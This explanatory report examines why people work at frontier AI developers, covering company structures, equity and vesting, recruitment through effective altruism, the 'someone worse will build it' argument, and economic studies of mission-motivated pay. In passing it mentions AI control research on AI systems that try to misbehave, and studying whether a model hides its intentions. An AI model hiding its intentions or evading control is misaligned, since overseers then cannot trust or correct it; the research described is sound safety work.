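# Idealism and Careerism Among Employees of AI Developers

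## What do idealism and careerism mean inside an AI company?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) notes that many such companies began as idealistic research labs with a culture of open science. Several still describe their purpose in charitable terms. They also pay their staff very well. Employees may believe in the purpose, or want the money, the status and the interesting problems, or both.

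The mix of idealism and careerism matters to outsiders because employees are often the first to see that something has gone wrong, and their motives may affect whether they speak up. There is little direct research on these workforces, so much of what anyone can say about them relies on older studies of hospitals, charities, public agencies and other places where people work partly for a cause.

### The companies and their stated purposes

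OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Our structure* states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, "benefits all of humanity". Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for shareholders. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47%.

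Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in July 2026, put the company's staff at roughly 4,500. That number may already be out of date, since Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reported that the company planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 as part of a push to sell its products to businesses.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together control 50.1%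 of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Other employees receive a special class of share that carries votes on a few matters and no claim on the company's profits. The company had 5,300 employees when it listed, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026).

The other three developers are part of much larger businesses. Google DeepMind is a division of Google and says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has an AI division whose stated aim is to put "personal superintelligence" in everyone's hands. Elon Musk founded xAI to "understand the universe", and in 2026 merged it into the rocket company SpaceX. The parent companies' headcounts include many thousands of people whose work is unrelated to building AI models, so they can't be used to estimate how many people work on AI.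 Google and Meta are also ordinary corporations, with no special legal duty to pursue the purposes their AI divisions announce.

Even in a public benefit corporation, the duty to weigh the public purpose falls on the directors, while an engineer or a salesperson signs an ordinary employment contract. A stated mission is therefore poor evidence of why any particular person took a job at a company, though it is good evidence of how the company presents itself.

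### How the companies pay their staff

Equity, which is pay in company shares or the promise of shares, is often a larger part of the package than salary. Fortune (2026), citing Wall Street Journal figures, reports that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000. Curi describes packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers.

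Employees come to own these shares gradually over a set period, a process called vesting. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the standard start-up arrangement as four years of vesting with a one-year "cliff", a waiting period before the first shares arrive. Suppose an engineer is granted 4,800 shares on that schedule, with monthly vesting after the first year. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. At twelve months she receives 1,200 shares, then 100 a month until the end of the fourth year. Without the cliff, she could leave after three months and keep 300.

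OpenAI halved its vesting cliff to six months in April 2025 and removed it in December. According to Fortune (2025), the aim was to let new hires take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. Competition for staff made the change easier to grant, and xAI reportedly did something similar.

Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell because they have no public market. A Google employee can sell vested shares on the stock exchange, subject to the company's trading rules. An OpenAI employee usually has to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for a buyer to purchase shares from staff at a fixed price during a short window. In the late 2024 offer, the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, and only people who had been granted stock units more than two years earlier could take part (Fortune,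 2024). A sale in October 2025 totaled $6.6 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026). Before that buyback, Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion.

Averages are a misleading measure of this wealth. Fore estimates that Anthropic's employees held $232 billion at the listing price, or about $44 million each, with at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more. If the total includes the seven co-founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else falls to roughly $18 million, and someone who joined last spring probably has far less.

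### The vocabulary

Arguments about AI developers' employees easily go wrong because everyday words such as "loyal" have several meanings. The table defines each term and gives an example from ordinary working life.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idealism | Working somewhere because one believes the work serves a purpose beyond oneself and the firm | A lawyer joins a legal-aid office because she thinks poor tenants deserve a defence |
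| Careerism | Working somewhere for pay, status, skills or future options | A graduate joins a famous accountancy firm because the name will open doors |
| Mission attachment | Commitment to the purpose an organisation states | A nurse cares about treating homeless patients and would move to any clinic that did it better |
| Organisational identification | The degree to which people define themselves by membership of their organisation | A bus driver says "we" when he talks about the bus company and takes criticism of it personally |
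| Voice | Telling those in charge that something is wrong or should change | A cook tells the owner that the fridge is too warm |
| Silence | Withholding a concern one has | Another cook has noticed the fridge too, but fears losing shifts and keeps quiet |
| Exit | Leaving the organisation, quietly or with a public explanation | A teacher resigns over a new discipline policy |
| Whistleblowing | Disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation | A bookkeeper takes false invoices to the tax authority |

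Some of these overlap. A cook who reports the fridge to the head of food safety is using voice and may also be blowing the whistle. A teacher who explains the resignation in the local paper combines exit with public criticism. Silence means having a concern and not raising it, so an employee who says nothing because they see no problem is not silent in this sense, though the two look identical from outside.

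An employee can be both idealistic and careerist, or neither, though the two are often treated as opposite ends of one scale. The wording of a survey question can produce that opposition by itself. If a researcher asks staff to divide 100 points between "I believe in the mission" and "this job is good for my career", every point given to one answer is taken from the other, so the two scores will correlate at exactly −1 whatever the staff are like. If she instead asks for a separate rating of each statement from 1 to 7, an employee can rate both 7. Another can rate both 2, perhaps because they took the job for its availability and an office near home.

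It is easy to imagine employees at these companies scoring high on both idealism and careerism. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that nonprofits are preparing for large gifts from Anthropic's newly rich staff, and that the co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Someone who plans to donate most of a fortune can want a larger one for idealistic reasons and may also enjoy the prestige. We can't tell from a pledge how much each motive matters, and nobody yet knows how much ordinary employees will give.

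Low pay does not prove idealism either, because careerism as defined here includes the pursuit of status and future options. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no equity in the company and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fortune, but running one of the world's best-known companies gives him high status and many future options.

### Mission, company and leader

An engineer at OpenAI might feel loyal to the idea that AGI should benefit everyone, to the company and their colleagues, or to Altman. While the company prospers and Altman seems to serve the mission, all three loyalties lead to the same conduct, and the engineer may not know which is strongest. But if a rival looks more likely to build AI safely, an engineer attached to the mission has a reason to wish the rival well or go and work there, while one who identifies with the company does not. If the board dismisses Altman,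 an engineer loyal to him may leave too.

OpenAI describes its public benefit corporation as a structure in which "mission and commercial success advance together." An employee who accepts that description never has to choose between the mission and the company, while one who doubts it has to judge case by case whether what helps the business also helps humanity.

At Anthropic the distinction has a legal counterpart. A trust exists to keep the company to its public purpose, while the founders hold most of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, a serious dispute could force employees to choose between the founders' and the trustees' readings of the mission, and believing in the mission would not settle that choice.

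The missions are also broad enough that employees who believe in them can disagree about how fast the company should move. One may want it to move faster because they think curing diseases soon would benefit humanity most, while a colleague who fears a catastrophe may want it to slow down. Both could get the top score on any measure of attachment to the mission. Curi describes a case at Anthropic in which the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, while several colleagues endorsed the concerns but stayed. Because people who shared at least some of the same concerns made different choices, whether someone leaves or stays is not a reliable sign of how much they care.

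### Why motives are hard to measure

People have reasons to give flattering accounts of themselves. Job applicants sound better if they mention the mission rather than the shares, and a well-paid employee may sincerely come to remember the mission as the reason for taking the job. Accounts of who influenced a company can be self-serving too. OpenAI's staff and the company each gave an explanation that suited them for its shift from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped to push the company to change, while a spokesperson credited what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology.

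Leaders also speak for their staff. Carrigan's *Taking the AGI pill* discusses Altman's statement that most people at OpenAI had already gone through a hard, exciting and terrifying process of coming to terms with AGI. For now, this is an executive's description of what several thousand other people thought and felt, and Carrigan argues for a sociology that would study the process empirically.

Confidentiality further limits the evidence. Staff at these companies handle trade secrets and security information that they have a duty to protect. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. An employee with doubts about the company may reasonably decide that an interview with a stranger is not worth the risk.

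Employees who talk to reporters are an unrepresentative sample. They are more likely to have a grievance, a cause or a public reputation, and reporters seek out senior researchers above all. Yet OpenAI's planned expansion depends heavily on selling to businesses, and a sales manager who joined in 2026 may have little in common with a scientist who joined when it was a small nonprofit lab. Open letters have a similar limit. Curi counts more than 1,000 AI company employees who signed one petition on slowing the pace of development, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ nearly ten times as many people. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never got round to it.

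What employees do, like what they say, has more than one explanation. In the October 2025 sale, OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares although the company had authorised more than $10 billion, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Anthropic's staff likewise sold less in early 2026 than investors had reportedly offered to buy. Employees may have kept their shares because they believed in the company's purpose or because they expected the price to rise. 金融界 suggests that some Anthropic employees expected to do better after the public listing. Long service is just as ambiguous, since a person with two years of unvested shares has a strong reason to stay whatever they believe.

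A representative survey would avoid some of these problems. It would need a random sample from a full list of employees and anonymity that they trusted, which in practice requires the company's cooperation. No one appears to have published such a survey for any frontier developer. The companies may well ask their own staff about morale and motives, as many large employers do, but outsiders cannot check unpublished results. Any claim about what "most" employees of these companies want therefore rests on partial evidence.

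## Why do people join AI developers?

There is no representative survey of why people join AI developers, so the evidence comes from what staff tell interviewers and friends, and from what they write when they change jobs. Some say they want to benefit humanity, or to make a dangerous technology safer from the inside. Others mention computing power, talented colleagues, prestige or money. A newer reason is the fear that people who own no part of an AI company will have little economic power once machines do most of the work.

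### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has asked researchers this question directly. For a personal project, she interviewed friends, acquaintances and strangers from the frontier developers about what they expected AI to do to the world. Each conversation was off the record and lasted about an hour. The interviews helped prompt her essay in the New York Times on 30 April 2026. New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026) quotes its opening, in which Sun writes that most people she knows in the industry think the median person is "screwed".

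Sun described the interviews on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. In them, she asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades and no special interest in AI. Most said they had no idea. Whether libertarian, leftist or uninterested in politics, they expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years. Sun then asked why they were building it.

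The more common answer, by Sun's estimate, was that the potential benefits justified the risk. These researchers hoped that AI would cure diseases, make goods far cheaper and free people from demeaning work. Others thought that the path of technology was already set and that somebody would build AI more capable than people with or without them, so they might as well take part, try to make the product safer and, in Sun's paraphrase, "get my bag" (make money). The researchers who gave this second answer apparently saw no conflict between its public-spirited and selfish reasons.

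Sun also heard from a few influential people, at a conference and on a walk, that they did not much mind whether humans or machines ran the future. She considers this a niche view and does not present it as a typical reason for taking a job.

Her evidence is suggestive, but nobody can turn it into percentages. She didn't say how many researchers she interviewed, and the more than 50 interviews for the essay that she mentions in jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China* include economists and policy experts. Her friends may also resemble one another, and she has her own view, which is that she would probably not build a technology she thought had a 10% chance of killing everyone. On the other hand, a researcher who wants the money risks much less by admitting it to an off-the-record interviewer than to his employer.

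### Computing power, colleagues and prestige

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that leading researchers move between companies not only for pay but also for computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical ideas. Frontier models need far more chips than most universities can afford, so a researcher who wants to experiment on the largest models has few possible employers.

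This applies to people who worry about AI as much as to those who don't. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised August 2024) points out that safety researchers inside a developer may get stronger models, more information and better collaborators. 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd argued in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a safety technique helps only if someone works through the details of putting it into a product, and that the developers' own staff are best placed to do that. He added that good research also happens elsewhere. Redwood Research, a small independent group, helped to pioneer AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave.

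Wanting computing power therefore reveals little about a researcher's motives. One researcher may want ten thousand chips to find out whether a model hides its intentions, another may want them for a paper that will build her reputation, and the same person may have both motives.

People also join for the colleagues. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, recommends the developers for their concentration of talented people, whose mentoring and daily feedback improve a newcomer's work. It also lists career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make a later job easier to get. That is a careerist reason, though someone may want career capital so they can do more good later.

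Prestige depends on whose respect a person wants. Sun told 80,000 Hours that in the start-up and venture capital world, "doomer" has become an insult for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Among technical researchers, safety work has considerable status, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. So a young researcher can join a safety team out of conviction and also gain the respect of the people who matter most to her career. An executive recruiter told Axios that people move between companies partly for money and partly because of "some ego about changing the world", a motive in which idealism is hard to separate from the desire for personal credit.

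### Money and the fear of having no stake

Some recruits receive offers that are hard to refuse, and others wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a public listing. Axios also describes researchers who think their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. A researcher who expects her skills to command high pay for only three more years has a strong reason to take a well-paid job now. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said even very well-off clients often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended.

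People in Silicon Valley half-jokingly call the worst case the "permanent underclass", meaning people who own no capital and can no longer earn a living because machines do their jobs. In *Will AI create a permanent underclass?*, Sun told Truex she believes the idea has spread because highly educated people never expected to face such a threat. She accepts that few take the phrase literally, but she told 80,000 Hours that many young workers had privately given this fear as their reason for seeking a job at an AI developer. She has also seen independent writers and policy advocates leave their work for such jobs.

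The fear doesn't quite explain the choice of employer. Anyone with savings can buy shares in Google or Meta, and since November 2026 in Anthropic too, without working there. But a job offers a much larger holding than most young people could ever buy. It is more accurate to say that people fear having too small a stake. That is closer to an ordinary wish for wealth, though a belief about the future makes it more urgent.

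The belief that AI will soon transform the economy can strengthen both idealism and the desire for financial gain. Suppose two engineers receive identical offers that include shares, and only one holds this belief. She has more reason than her colleague to care how the technology turns out and more reason to want the shares. If this belief spreads through the industry, both motives will grow together, so a rise in one will be poor evidence of a decline in the other.

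Joe Carlsmith has written unusually openly about having both idealistic and self-interested motives. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he left a large charitable funder for a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He puts the chance that technology from companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He still decided to accept shares, at least for the time being, with donations in mind but also security, freedom and helping his family. When a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking them, Carlsmith replied, "I care about both altruistic and non-altruistic values." He was answering in public and had a reputation to protect, but someone who wanted only to look good could have mentioned just the donations.

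### "If I do not build it, someone worse will"

The fatalistic answer that Sun heard contains an argument, and it deserves a careful look because it lets people who fear AI build it with a clear conscience. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not I take part.
2. If I stay out, whoever builds it in my place will be less careful.
3. From the inside, I can reduce the danger by more than my work adds to it.
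4. Therefore I should join.

The claim "if I don't build it, someone else will" is almost certainly true of a single engineer, since no one person can stop the industry by turning down a job. Sun's researchers made the same claim about whole companies, saying that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. The claim is less certain for the industry as a whole. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a temporary pause that included China might become politically possible within a few years. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, observed that companies create the race when each feels obliged to win because its rivals are worse. The race is inevitable partly because so many people act as if it were. This is a serious criticism of the companies' leaders, but it is weaker against a new recruit, whose refusal would leave the race much as it was.

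Recruits who say they are joining Anthropic because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead are often making the wrong comparison. If one of them declines, Anthropic will probably hire the next person on its shortlist, and the rival will be roughly where it was. The recruit usually has no idea whether that person would care less about safety than he does, which is the comparison that matters. The argument also assumes that the rival is less careful. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can all sincerely believe that theirs is the most responsible developer, but at most one group can be right.

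A person's job mainly determines whether they can reduce the danger by more than they add to it. 80,000 Hours argues that most roles at these companies, from engineering to sales and human resources, chiefly speed up the arrival of powerful AI. It makes an exception for safety research, internal safety policy and protecting models from theft. Labenz brought up an argument, which he thinks came from Redwood Research, that even about ten concerned people inside a careless company could do a lot of good, because they could at least get the company to adopt the precautions that take the least effort, which often bring the largest gains. Todd thinks the idea is worth considering but doubts that many people could carry it out. He said that most people who disagree with their company's mission last only a couple of years.

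Some people defend even jobs that make AI more powerful by arguing that one person adds very little. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours estimated that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had about 6,000 authors in 2021. One more researcher would then add only 1/6,000 to the field, while the skills and influence they gained might do much more for safety. But the total harm may be enormous, so even a small share of it could be large. If AI has the 10% chance of killing everyone that Sun mentions, the expected loss in a world of eight billion people is 800 million lives, or about 133,000 for each of 6,000 researchers. An extra researcher would mostly bring forward a danger that others would create anyway, so the true figure would be much lower, though not necessarily small.

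The most damaging objection is that the recruit reasons inconsistently. He assumes that the harmful work would happen without him, so he adds no harm, but he also assumes that his presence will make the product safer. 80,000 Hours disputes the first assumption. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects that person to do it better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, he will do more harm than the runner-up would. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that developers are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit increases the total amount of work rather than just displacing someone.

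Some recruits can avoid the inconsistency, because a person whose skills are easy to replace may still have unusual values. Suppose two equally able candidates apply for a post that decides whether a model is safe to release. One would delay the release on weak evidence of danger, and the other would delay it only if there were proof. Hiring the cautious candidate changes the outcome without speeding anything up. If the same two people applied for a job making training runs faster, they would do almost identical work, and the cautious one's caution would rarely affect it. The argument can justify taking the first job but does very little to justify taking the second, and most jobs at these companies are closer to the second.

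### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys have larger samples than Sun's interviews but seldom ask why people chose their employer. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. The survey predates both ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic, so its results are dated.

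Respondents rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Among technology companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively high, while Facebook (now Meta) scored lowest of the American ones. Non-governmental scientific associations scored higher than any company, averaging above 2. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

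These answers suggest that many researchers in 2019 thought about an employer's conduct as well as its pay, but they don't show that conduct decided where anyone worked. Respondents could say they trusted OpenAI more than Facebook, or threaten to resign over a hypothetical weapon, without giving anything up. The sample consisted of conference authors regardless of employer, and people with strong views on ethics may have been more willing to complete a 15-minute survey. Most of the earlier surveys that Zhang and colleagues list asked researchers to forecast AI progress, though a few covered military work or plans to emigrate.

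The most recent evidence on doctoral students is second-hand. A friend of Sun's who is studying for a PhD in AI at Berkeley said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to join AI developers, and that some had chosen dissertation topics to improve their chances. If that is accurate, the jobs now influence what some students study. But this is one friend's estimate for one department, and it doesn't show how many were after money, computing power or a chance to make AI safer.

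### Effective altruism as a recruiting channel

Some of those who join to reduce the danger from AI learned about it from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that effective altruists, people who study threats to human survival, and AI safety researchers have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

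Ahmed and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI, and resolves to spend her career reducing them. She then takes a job building large language models at a technology company. They consider this close to a path that real people take. A movement that fears AI can supply workers to the companies that make it, because it teaches its members that the problem is urgent, and many of the jobs that seem relevant are at those companies.

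In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya tells the true story of Gabe. When he was new at Harvard, someone gave him a book about threats to humanity's survival. He joined a handful of students who discussed the subject each week in a dining hall, then went to a workshop, a technical boot camp and an internship at Redwood Research. He became director of Harvard's AI safety group and applied to AI developers, and several people persuaded him to join OpenAI. At almost every step he met someone who pointed him to the next one, which may have mattered as much as any argument he read.

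Asya works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which pays for much of this network. In 2023 the funder surveyed 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes or seemed likely to, including some employees of AI developers. Each named up to four main influences on their career. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, with 20%. The survey is also dated now, and it can't be used to estimate what share of developers' staff came this way, because the funder chose people who were already in or near the field. The funder was also partly measuring the success of its own grants. Among these people, though, organised recruitment clearly worked, and the funding has continued. Asya's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, some of it to groups that train people for jobs outside the developers.

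80,000 Hours has grown warier of the companies. In June 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety". It told people early in their careers that what they learned there would generally matter more than the direct effects of their work. By July 2024, some readers openly disagreed with the organisation. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and urged 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs there.

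The following month, Koehler (2024) announced a revised guide in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* because events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about such jobs. The new verdict was "it's complicated", and the guide advised readers to avoid most roles unless they trusted the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed, and to be ready to quit. Todd still called the question complicated in 2026. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people should question their motives when they conclude that the best way to help the world is to join a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well.

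The advisers have interests of their own. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. To its credit, the organisation became more critical of the developers despite that tie. But it has never told safety-minded readers to avoid the developers altogether, and a student who takes its advice may still join Anthropic.

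### Did the mix change as the companies grew?

The early developers offered less certain rewards. Sun, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind nearly ran out of money because investors would not back scientists with no product and no business plan. People who joined then could hardly count on getting rich, but they could hope for fascinating work and a place in scientific history. In May 2024, a reputation for caution was still a strong attraction. Jan Leike had just left OpenAI, where he had helped lead safety research, for Anthropic, and Fortune described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of discontent like his.

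Two years later, a source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about the opposite kind of recruit, people who came for the money rather than the mission. This is one unnamed person's account, with no indication of how many recruits he had in mind. It is still plausible, because the company was growing fast, its shares were about to make many of its staff rich, and its culture interview can't show for certain why an applicant wants to join.

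Growth could dilute idealism even if nobody's beliefs changed. Suppose a hypothetical company has 500 employees, 400 of whom joined mainly for the mission. It hires another 4,800, and half of them join for the same reason. The company now has 2,800 idealists, seven times as many as before, but their share has fallen from 80% to 53%. Whether idealism has declined at a real company can therefore depend on whether we count the idealists or measure their share of the workforce.

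Anthropic's listing may provide a rough test of how much money matters to recruits. Until November 2026, new staff could hope for the jump in value that often comes when a private company goes public. People who join now get shares at the market price, while recruits to OpenAI can still hope for a listing. If Anthropic starts losing candidates to OpenAI whom it would once have hired, money probably mattered a good deal to them. If it doesn't, the mission may be part of the reason, but a rising share price may be too.

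## How much pay will people give up for a mission?

Anyone can say they work for a mission, so economists look for people who accept less money to do it. If two jobs differ only in their purpose and someone takes the one that pays $20,000 less, the purpose is worth at least $20,000 to that person. Real jobs also differ in many other ways. At AI developers, the most troublesome difference is in the shares employees receive, because nobody knows what they will be worth.

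### A model of workers who care

The best-known economic model of workers who care about a mission is in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004). In the model, an employer hires one worker for one project, which either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, *e*, is the probability of success, so an effort of 0.6 means a 60% chance. Effort reduces the worker's payoff by *e*²/2, so each extra bit is more tiring than the last.

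The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage, *w*, plus a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction from success, worth θ (theta) in money. θ is zero for workers who care only about pay. Workers with a mission of their own have a lower θ at an employer with a different mission than at one that shares theirs.

The worker accepts the job if

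*e*(*b* + θ) + *w* − *e*²/2 ≥ *u*

where *u* is the value of the worker's best alternative, such as a rival's offer, after subtracting the effort it would take. Once hired, the worker keeps trying harder until the next bit of effort costs more than it brings in, which happens at *e* = *b* + θ. Substituting this into the first formula gives a simpler acceptance condition:

(*b* + θ)²/2 + *w* ≥ *u*

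The bonus and the satisfaction appear only as a sum, so a worker who cares more will accept a smaller bonus and work just as hard. When the rival offer is good enough to affect the bonus, the employer pays a bonus of √(2(*u* − *w*)) − θ, so each dollar of satisfaction (θ) lowers the bonus by a dollar.

Suppose the fixed wage is zero, success is worth $700,000 to the employer, and the worker's alternative is worth $180,000 to her. With money measured in millions, a worker who doesn't care about the mission needs a bonus of 0.6, or $600,000, for success. She succeeds 60% of the time, so her expected pay is $360,000. A worker who personally values success at $200,000 (her θ) accepts a bonus of $400,000 and succeeds equally often. Her expected pay is $240,000, a third less than the first worker's, and the employer's expected profit is $180,000 instead of $60,000.

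Because this saving depends on a shared mission, workers and employers both gain from finding a good match. Besley and Ghatak prove that in any stable arrangement, motivated workers work for employers who share their mission, since mismatched pairs could do better by switching. An employer can also move its mission closer to what its workers want. In Besley and Ghatak's example, the best compromise is halfway between the employer's preferred mission and the workers', and it produces more effort for a smaller bonus. But good matching can entrench resistance to innovation, according to the abstract of the published version, *Competition and incentives with motivated agents* (2005).

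The model assumes that employers know exactly how much each worker cares, but an applicant might hide their devotion to get a higher salary or exaggerate it to get the job. The model also treats θ as a fixed sum that doesn't grow with the rival's offer. In the example, a devotion worth $200,000 removes a third of the bonus, but it would be only 0.2% of a $100 million package. If the model is right, only people extremely devoted to a mission will turn down offers that large for its sake alone.

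### What the wage studies measured

We can't learn much about θ by comparing average salaries at charities and banks, because the two may attract people of different ability. Stern (2004) avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by studying postdoctoral biologists who held several job offers at once. Some offers came from employers that let researchers take part in open science, for instance by publishing results.

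Suppose a brilliant biologist can earn $120,000 at a firm that lets her publish or $140,000 at one that doesn't, while an average biologist can earn $80,000 or $95,000 at the same two firms. If she takes the job that allows publishing and he takes the other, jobs that allow publishing appear to pay $25,000 more. Comparing each person's own offers shows that they pay $20,000 less for her and $15,000 less for him.

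Stern compared the job offers each person received and found that jobs with more science paid less, even after he left out university posts. The result did not hold when he compared offers across people instead. A 1999 working-paper version of the study put the pay reduction at about 25%.

Of the wage studies, Stern's comes closest to the situation of AI researchers, since his biologists were highly trained and choosing among real job offers. But publishing also builds a reputation, so a scientist may accept less now to earn more later. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need from firms with different publishing policies. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give it up. Sauermann and Roach warn that people who accept lower wages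 to publish because it helps their careers may demand higher wages later or leave. An AI researcher who accepts a lower salary in the hope that the company's share price will rise is making a similar investment.

In field experiments, researchers can rule out differences in ability by choosing at random who hears about an employer's good works. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very short paid tasks, and analysed answers from 434 of them. Each named the lowest payment, between nothing and 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. Burbano then drew the payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum.

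Workers who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents other workers asked for. This difference was only marginally significant, but it was much larger among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. When they hadn't read about the giving, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and reading about it removed most of this premium.

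In a second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers, and 79 people submitted bids. Those who had read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the $130.59 average among the others. A few very high bids widened this gap, which shrinks to roughly $30 without the most extreme ones. The message also promised excellent service to customers, so Burbano couldn't isolate the effect of social responsibility.

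She also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they had interpreted the message. Those who took it as a sign that the employer would treat them well tended to ask for less pay. Once she controlled for that, feeling good about the employer had no clear relationship with the pay they asked for. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a worthy mission can attract selfish people too. A job seeker who cares little about humanity might still reason that an AI developer with high principles is less likely to cheat its staff.

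Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They emailed further details to 1,103 people who had shown interest. They offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and told some people that the company charged charitable clients only what the work cost. The share who then applied was as follows.

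| | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No social message | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Social message | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The message raised applications by about a quarter, roughly three-quarters as much as the extra $4 an hour did. Hedblom and colleagues hired 170 of the applicants for ten days. They estimate that the people the message attracted finished each piece of work in about 15% less time and were slightly more accurate. The higher wage and the message also had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a mission partly replaces pay, but an employer who wants the best applicants may do better offering both, as the leading AI developers do.

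None of the applicants had to take a lower wage for a better cause, so the experiment shows that a purpose attracts people but not how much pay they would give up for it. The percentages from either field experiment can't safely be applied to people who earn millions. An 11% discount on a 16-cent task is less than 2 cents, while on a $10 million package it is $1.1 million. But a rich researcher might miss that money less and so give up a larger share.

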